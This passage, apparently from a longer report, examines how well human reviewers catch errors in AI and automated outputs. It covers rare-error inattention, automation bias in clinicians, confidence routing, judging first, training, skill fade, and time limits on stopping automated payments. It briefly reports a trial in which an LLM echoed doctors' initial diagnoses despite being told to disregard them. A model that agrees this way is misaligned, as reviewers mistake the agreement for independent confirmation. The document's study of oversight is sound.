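| Much better, no effective review | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The total rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Reviewers cannot miss more errors than the software makes, so the new software is certain to reduce the total if it makes fewer errors before review than the old software left after review. These are rates, so the number of errors could still rise if the office gives the new software much more work, and the harm could rise if the remaining errors are more serious.

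Strong AI models now fail on easy tasks so rarely that reviewers may lose attention. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the five averaged 86%. A reviewer who sees a model answer a question correctly might reasonably stop checking that kind of question, and then miss the model's failure on a slightly different version. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so errors on ordinary easy work are probably even rarer and harder to stay alert for.

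Invented references may also be becoming rarer. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, in which the newest models almost never cited a nonexistent source. But the article also quotes a researcher who warns that fabricated references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. An editor usually can't tell which model an author used, and has less and less reason to expect a check to find anything.

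### Volume and time per item

A reviewer who has to approve 300 outputs in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If reading the source for each output takes three minutes, even a conscientious reviewer must skim some sources or skip them.

The best-known dispute over review time concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code and flags claims that do not meet the company's coverage policies. A Cigna doctor then signs off on the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors did not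 see patient records.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which each side summarised its case, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered care, and that doctors can approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna argued that doctors can do this efficiently because the policies already take account of the medical evidence, and that they would overturn a denial on appeal if the patient supplied information showing that the treatment was necessary. In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

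Nobody can read a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors must have known the policies already or denied claims in batches without considering each one, as the patients allege. But more time with the same information might not have helped much. If the policy rules out a test for a particular diagnosis, comparing two codes is enough to decide the claim. The doctor's judgement is most useful when the code is incomplete or the patient is unusual, and the evidence for that is in the patient's record.

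The case is still going. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the decision to let these claims continue to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the patients would have until 15 March to reply.

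Poor drafts also use up reviewers' time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, in a health system whose software drafts the doctors' replies. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, or failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, the AI suggested telling a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her acid reflux drug might require some changes to her diet, but the doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

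The researchers measured how much doctors would need to edit the drafts, not how long editing took, so the study doesn't establish that the drafts slow doctors down overall. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks that changing 75% of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the message from scratch, and guesses that doctors would need to change less than 30% for the benefit to be substantial. Training the models on how individual doctors communicate reduced editing by 26%. This would free time for checking, but it might also make a wrong draft sound more like the doctor who has to catch the error.

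### What people choose to check

Reviewers who lack the time to check everything, or do not think it necessary, choose what to check. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Thirty-six of them had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient.

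If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs, these users can catch at most 70% of errors by reading line by line, and only if they miss none in the outputs they check. They may do better if they choose well what to read closely, for instance by checking medication lists and skimming routine paragraphs. The survey does not distinguish sensible choices from carelessness. It also relies on people's own estimates, and some may have overstated how much they check.

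Users who trusted AI more tended to check less, with a correlation of −0.31. Those who had encountered a significant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Encountering an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations. Likewise, trust may discourage checking, or people who seldom check may keep trusting the software because they seldom see it fail.

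If seeing errors keeps people checking, more accurate software will make them check less. Reviewers who do check may still defer to a wrong suggestion instead of correcting it.

### Remedies for inattention

Smaller queues help when reviewers lack the time to open the evidence, but they may do little to help reviewers catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and other researchers tried for helping people find rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not work, nor did having two people search together. The only method that worked was occasionally showing participants bursts of images in which targets were common and telling them whether they had been right.

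Those bursts also increased false alarms, which can be a problem when nearly every output is correct. Suppose ten outputs in a thousand are wrong. If a remedy helps the reviewer catch two more of them but raises the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, the reviewer will also reject about ten more correct outputs.

*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* concludes that adding unimportant targets is a poor way to help people find important ones, because people still miss the important ones while those remain relatively rare. If a manager plants spelling mistakes in letters to keep staff alert, the staff may catch more spelling mistakes but still miss rarer, more serious errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are extra cases with a known target, and found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. In *Graded prioritisation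 of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but rarity influenced the search more than the reward did.

Rotation replaces reviewers before they tire. It suits live monitoring, where a signal may disappear before a tired reviewer notices it, and should also help where people's minds wander during a long shift. But each new reviewer sees the same stream of mostly correct outputs and will soon stop expecting errors.

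A checklist can direct a reviewer to errors they would not think to look for. The question "Is every allergy in the recording also in the note?" prompts a doctor to check the recording, whereas a doctor could answer "Is the note accurate?" after reading only the note. However, people can tick a box without looking. A law firm could instead require whoever checks a brief to attach the first page of every case it cites. This would expose invented cases, which have no page to attach, but not real cases that the brief misdescribes.

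### Sending only uncertain outputs to people

Even a reviewer with a clear task may end up redoing the software's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, although they found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

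Marking an answer independently is a good way to find a wrong mark, but there was no time to mark every answer this way. The participants proposed checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, or those that would cause a student to fail. Some wanted to begin where the AI was least confident. Others considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the work more pleasant without necessarily finding more errors. The researchers did not measure how many errors each approach would catch.

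Routing by confidence means sending people only the outputs that the software scores as uncertain. This shortens the queue and, if the scores are informative, makes errors more common in it, which should counter the prevalence effect. Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and sends the 1,000 least certain to reviewers. If these contain 120 of the errors, 12% of the outputs reviewers see will be wrong, instead of 2%. With more time and more reason to look, reviewers might catch 96 of the 120 errors (80%).

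The other 80 errors take effect without anyone seeing them. Reviewers missed another 24, so the whole system catches only 96 of the 200 errors, or 48%. Routing is still better if the same staff would catch fewer than 96 errors when reviewing all 10,000 outputs. But better reviewers could not raise the detection rate above 60%, because 40% of the errors never reach them.

Software can report high confidence in a wrong answer for several reasons. A confidence score depends on the information the software has, so if a hospital file contains another patient's test results, the software may assign high confidence to a conclusion that fits the other patient. The score may also be unreliable for cases unlike those the developers used to build the system. Software that follows fixed rules may have no measure of uncertainty, so a program with last year's tax threshold will apply it to every bill without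 a warning.

Even when confidence scores are accurate, some high-confidence outputs are wrong. If the software is 99% confident in each of 9,000 outputs and is right 99% of the time, 90 of them are wrong. Reviewing more outputs would catch some of these errors, but people would also have to read more correct outputs.

An organisation can reduce the harm by also routing outputs to reviewers according to how serious a mistake would be. A hospital might have someone check every dose of a dangerous drug, whatever the software's confidence score. The organisation can also have reviewers examine a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. This will stop few errors directly, but without it nobody would find out how many errors the routing misses.

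## How the automated answer influences the reviewer

A doctor who reads an automatically drafted reply in full may still send its mistake to the patient, because the draft has already shaped the doctor's thinking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist reports a harmless shadow as a tumour because the software marked it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

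### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typing error in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

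PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error in each of four faulty AI drafts. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis, and that between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so a hospital would be wrong to treat edits as proof of careful review.

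Every message came with a draft, so the experiment can't show how many doctors would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies. Doctors may also treat drafts differently at work than in the experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used.

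Experience offers some protection against errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

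| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so in a clinic. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment also compared scans that had right suggestions with scans that had wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans unaided.

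*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine people read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some of the marks wrongly identified harmless vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when the marks were not shown, but in only seven of 30 when they were. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. With only about three readers at each level, this is weak evidence that experience can fully protect reviewers from being misled by false marks.

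For errors of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but it suggests that people can read the absence of a mark as advice that nothing is wrong.

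### Anchoring, confirmation bias and lack of knowledge

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. An insurance clerk who would have valued a claim at $600 from the file alone may settle on $850 after seeing an automated estimate of $900. Confirmation bias affects how people look for and interpret evidence. The same clerk might search for receipts that support $900 and give little weight to one that doesn't. A clerk who does not know the valuation rules has no good grounds for rejecting the estimate, even with an open mind. Showing the estimate later might reduce anchoring, but it would not teach the clerk the rules.

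A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. Software suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen share. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not. So most of the matching diagnoses may have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points estimates the software's influence, although it could be due to chance in a study this small.

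People defer to advice from other people as well as from computers. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Telling reviewers to distrust computers may therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to judge answers outside their expertise. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a guess, then questioned a language model they knew was usually right. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answers, since it answered three of each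 person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Telling people about a possible bonus did not help. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply switched to the right answer. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both.

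In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

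After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, and this was true even of those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think confirmation bias played a role, and that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer. For example, if an answer states a rule of contract law correctly but misapplies it, someone who looks up the rule will find that it was stated correctly. But the participants were not experts, so some may have searched fairly and misunderstood what they found. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

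### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested whether doctors resist wrong advice from a language model when they have learned how such models fail and can choose whether to consult one. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

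In the study reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group also had three cases with sound advice, so they probably lost more than 14 points on the cases with flawed advice.

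Every doctor in the trial had access to recommendations, so it does not show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong support reduced their accuracy below the baseline without support. The article also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

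In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes apart, and the researchers concluded that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could miss doctors who follow a wrong suggestion only occasionally, because their notes as a whole would look much the same.

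### When people add accuracy and when they subtract it

Whether people improve on software's answers depends largely on whether the people or the software do the task better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

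The differences here are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

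The first two rows below show the share of correct answers in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration. The last row shows median reasoning scores from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez, in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases with or without GPT-4.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 55% | 69% |
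| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 75% | 55% | 71% |
| Diagnosing written cases (Sánchez) | 92% | 74% | 76% |

The AI was equally accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, but people improved on its accuracy only for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will often overrule the AI when it is right.

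The more accurate the software is, the more right answers a reviewer can change to wrong ones. Suppose the software answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. If a reviewer corrects three of the five wrong answers but changes four of the right ones to wrong ones, 94 answers are correct after the review.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of the task, but the analysis can't show that this caused the improvement. In a benefits office, software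 might add up a claimant's income while an official decides whether the circumstances are exceptional, instead of both judging the whole claim.

According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* goes further, arguing that AI alone outperforms human-AI combinations when it is consistently better than people alone, so doctors who oversee AI might make care worse. This is a serious objection when reviewers have only the same information as the software and are worse at interpreting it, but a weaker one when they have other evidence. A pharmacist can phone the doctor who wrote a prescription, whereas someone judging a hotel review sees the same text as the AI. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who introduces a few trivial errors but stops one fatal dose may lower it and still do more good than harm.

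### Judging first

A reviewer can record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer, so that the answer cannot influence it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the model's analysis from the start. The others wrote their own diagnosis first, then gave it to the model and could revise it.

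Doctors scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis. They scored 82% when they judged first and 85% when the AI's analysis came first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI's analysis came first. Judging first added about a minute to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes, and a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions.

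These results are weak evidence against having doctors judge first as a safeguard. The model scored 87% alone, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. A fair test would compare judging before and after seeing the model's answer, using cases where the model is wrong.

The trial also found that the doctor's answer can influence the software. In a sample of cases, the model listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not received them and 48% of the time when it had, despite instructions to disregard them. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To prevent this influence, the software should produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests documenting both judgements independently before sharing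 a possible diagnosis, but describes this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

Making a judgement before seeing the automated answer is unlikely to help reviewers who know too little to judge well. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first study recorded a guess before consulting the model, but the guesses were barely better than chance and most people moved towards the model's answer. If reviewers do have the knowledge, an organisation could limit the extra work by asking for a short judgement on the most important point, such as the dose or the diagnosis, instead of a full draft.

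### Blind reading and withholding the answer

In a blind second reading, another person judges the case without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's decision, and someone resolves any disagreement. The software's answer cannot anchor the second reader or bias their search for evidence. This takes the time of a full second review, plus time to resolve disagreements. The benefit depends partly on how often both readers make the same mistake.

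Withholding the software's answer from the only reviewer costs less than adding a second reviewer, but it sacrifices most of the labour savings expected from the software. The reviewer also loses the software's help when its answer is right. The organisation can still compare the two answers afterwards and look into the differences.

Direct evidence on either remedy is scarce. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 freelancers who had seen the answers, but their results varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have held back the best participants and helped the weakest. The difference could also be chance, since the group had only ten people, who were not assigned at random.

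Breast screening provides stronger evidence, and it favours showing people the AI's output. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI-supported group, though that difference could be due to chance, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study, because AI can make readers miss more of the cancers it misses and still help them find more in total.

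Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at that part of the scan, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that people defer more when checking is harder. If the explanation is right, blind reading is most worthwhile for outputs that a reviewer can't check quickly against a source.

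### Training and warnings

Training reviewers on realistic failures means giving them cases that contain the software's typical errors and telling them afterwards what they missed. This takes reviewers' time, and someone has to collect the errors and update the collection when the software changes. The training might also make reviewers reject more correct outputs.

There is little evidence on whether training works. The doctors in Pakistan followed flawed advice despite 20 hours of training, but the study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with practice using a chatbot, and notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training remains limited. The programmers' results are more hopeful, since they caught more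 silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice alone may explain the improvement.

The content of the practice cases probably matters. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions because they wanted radiologists to trust the system. A hospital that introduces software by showing staff its successes may unintentionally have the same effect.

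Warnings about particular outputs have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

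The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the traffic light is a second automated check as well as a reminder to be careful. It requires running three more models and will sometimes give a false warning. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light may be green and make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

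### The reviewer's expertise and how it fades

A reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to recognise the software's errors without its help. Knowing about AI does not replace that knowledge. In the coding experiment, programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI agents did not.

Knowledge that the software lacks is particularly useful to a reviewer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy improves accuracy without requiring any skill at finding faults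 in the model's reasoning, but it will work less well as models come to know more of what people know. A reviewer's most lasting advantage may be information that never reaches the software, such as how ill a patient looks.

An organisation can test reviewers' expertise by having them judge cases without the software and comparing their accuracy with the software's. It should do this separately for each important kind of case, because an official who is worse than the software at ordinary claims may be much better at claims from people with unusual living arrangements, and could review only those.

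Reviewers may lose expertise once they rely on the software. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, the specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. It also did not test whether the loss would last.

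Trainees who rely on automated answers may never develop the expertise to review them. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may accept a model's answer too early and get less practice at working out possible diagnoses themselves. A hospital's next generation of reviewers could then lack the knowledge needed to correct the software, despite having plenty of experience with it.

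Regular work without the software might preserve skills, and Sánchez proposes testing how well people perform without it, but neither measure has strong evidence yet. Unassisted work can also harm patients. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it, so doctors who practise without AI will probably miss some growths they would otherwise have found. Practising on recorded cases avoids that harm but takes time away from patients.

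## Time, authority and putting the correction into effect

A benefits officer may recognise a wrong payment and still fail to stop it. The money may leave before the officer can act, or only a supervisor may have permission to cancel it. Even a cancelled payment can go out if another system holds a copy of the original instruction.

### The time condition

Review before release can stop an error only if all the steps fit into the time that remains:

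queueing + reading + diagnosis + escalation + action < time until release

Diagnosis means working out what is wrong and what to do about it, and escalation means getting a decision from someone with more authority.

Suppose an automated payment takes effect 30 minutes after the software approves it. The payment waits 12 minutes for a reviewer, who needs 6 minutes to read the file and find that the amount is wrong. A supervisor then takes 10 minutes to authorise the cancellation, and cancelling takes another 5. These steps take 33 minutes in total, so the cancellation is three minutes too late. With these delays, the review would not stop any wrong payments even if the reviewer recognised all of them.

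If the reviewer spent 3 minutes reading instead of 6, the total would be exactly 30 minutes, which is still too late, and the reviewer would probably miss more errors. Letting the reviewer cancel payments without the supervisor would cut the total to 23 minutes.

Even then, some payments would wait longer than 12 minutes. Reading and cancelling take 11 minutes, so any payment that waits 19 minutes or more will go out before the reviewer can cancel it. If one payment in five waits that long, a perfect reviewer can stop at most 80% of the wrong ones. An office that looks only at its average waiting time will not notice this. The queue may also be longest when review matters most, because a software fault can produce many suspicious payments at once.

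The office can also change the deadline. If payments took effect after 45 minutes, the original 33-minute process would have 12 minutes to spare. Alternatively, the office can hold each payment until someone approves it, so that a slow review delays the payment instead of letting an error through. But if one payment in a hundred is wrong, holding them all delays 99 correct payments to guard against one error, so the office might hold only large or unusual payments. It should also check what happens when nobody responds, because if the software releases held payments automatically after a day, reviewers still have a one-day deadline.

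In staged release, the office sends out a small group of payments and reviews them before releasing the rest. If it has 1,000 to make and releases 50 first, a fault that affects every payment would cause 50 wrong payments instead of 1,000. Staged release does little about a one-off error, which will probably be among the other 950.

Some outputs are too urgent to hold for review. Delaying treatment for a heart attack could do more harm than the error a reviewer hopes to find. The FDA considers time pressure when it decides how to regulate software that advises clinicians.

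### Allowing for delays

Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers what operators do outside the control room to shut down a reactor safely after a fire. The plant should show that they have time to diagnose the need for an action, travel to the equipment, carry out the action and confirm that it worked. An office that reviews automated payments could easily leave out this confirmation, but a reviewer who presses "cancel" does not know that a payment has stopped until the payment system shows it.

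The NRC distinguishes an action that is feasible from one that is reliable. An action is shown to be feasible when at least one randomly selected crew completes it within the available time. It is reliable only if there is also extra time for whatever the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door or a slower crew. NRC staff once explored, but did not require, a standard margin equal to the demonstrated time. With that margin, the 23-minute payment review would need a deadline of at least 46 minutes.

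The people a plant relies on for these actions should not have other duties during the fire, such as fighting it. An office that relies on a reviewer to respond within minutes should not have that person answering phones as well. If a crew cannot complete the demonstration in time, the plant has to change the action or find another protection, such as automatic fire suppression. A separate nuclear standard, summarised by GlobalSpec, sets the time requirements used to decide whether a plant may leave a safety action to an operator or must automate it.

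### When an operator counts as a protection layer

Chemical plants and fuel depots also rely on people to respond to alarms. To judge how much that response reduces risk, their engineers often use layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, multiply this by the probability that each independent protection layer fails, and compare the result with a target. If a tank would start to overfill once in ten years and the response to the alarm fails one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once in a hundred years.

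*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, explains when engineers may count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. The group published it in 2009, after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The table applies the report's main requirements to a fuel tank and, by analogy, to a payment.

| Requirement | Operator filling a fuel tank | Reviewer of automated payments |
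|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | A high-priority alarm that other alarms do not hide | A warning that identifies the payment and the suspected fault |
| Enough time | The flow stops before the tank overflows | The cancellation takes effect before the money leaves |
| Trained person | Someone who is always present and has practised the response | Someone who knows the payment rules and has practised cancelling |
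| Feasible action | A working valve that the operator can reach | A working "cancel" button and permission to use it |
| Independence from the cause | A different sensor from the one that failed | Evidence other than the data that misled the software |

Engineers can build the necessary time into the design. In one of the report's examples, fuel enters a tank at 1,200 cubic metres an hour and stopping it takes five minutes. The level rises 20 centimetres in that time, so the alarm sounds 20 centimetres below the level that triggers an emergency shut-off. If stopping the flow took ten minutes, the alarm would have to sound 40 centimetres below it. According to the report, engineers should consider the worst case, including operators who are new or have never dealt with this alarm before. They should also be cautious about giving any credit for a response that may require the operator to consult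 a supervisor.

Independence is harder to judge. The simplest approach in the report is to assume that an operator who caused a problem will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. The report applies similar reasoning to checks by a second person. If the person who closed a valve shows a colleague which one it was, the colleague may confirm that it is closed without realising that it is the wrong valve. The check has no benefit if both people rely on the same wrong information. The same applies when a reviewer compares a payment with the incorrect income record that the software used.

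According to Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would refuse to credit a company's claim that an operator is an independent layer of protection if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor or has other demands on their time. A complete layer has to "detect, think and do", but Chambers notes that companies often consider only detection.

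Even a response that meets all the requirements can be credited with only a limited reduction in risk. For an ordinary alarm, the Buncefield group's report sets the lowest failure probability a company can assume at 0.1, or higher if the operator is under time pressure. This figure covers the sensor, the alarm and the valve as well as the person. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* similarly credits a "low integrity" alarm with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction has to meet a stricter engineering standard.

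The French industrial-risk institute INERIS cites typical values from that standard of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm and 0.5 to 1 for an action by a person under stress. INERIS's own method starts from a more favourable 0.01 for the human part alone and raises it when working conditions make the operator's task harder.

These are cautious planning values, and an organisation should not apply them to document review. An operator who hears an alarm knows something needs attention, but a reviewer reading a fluent draft usually has no such signal. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed two thirds of the errors in their AI drafts, far more than one in ten.

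### Knight Capital

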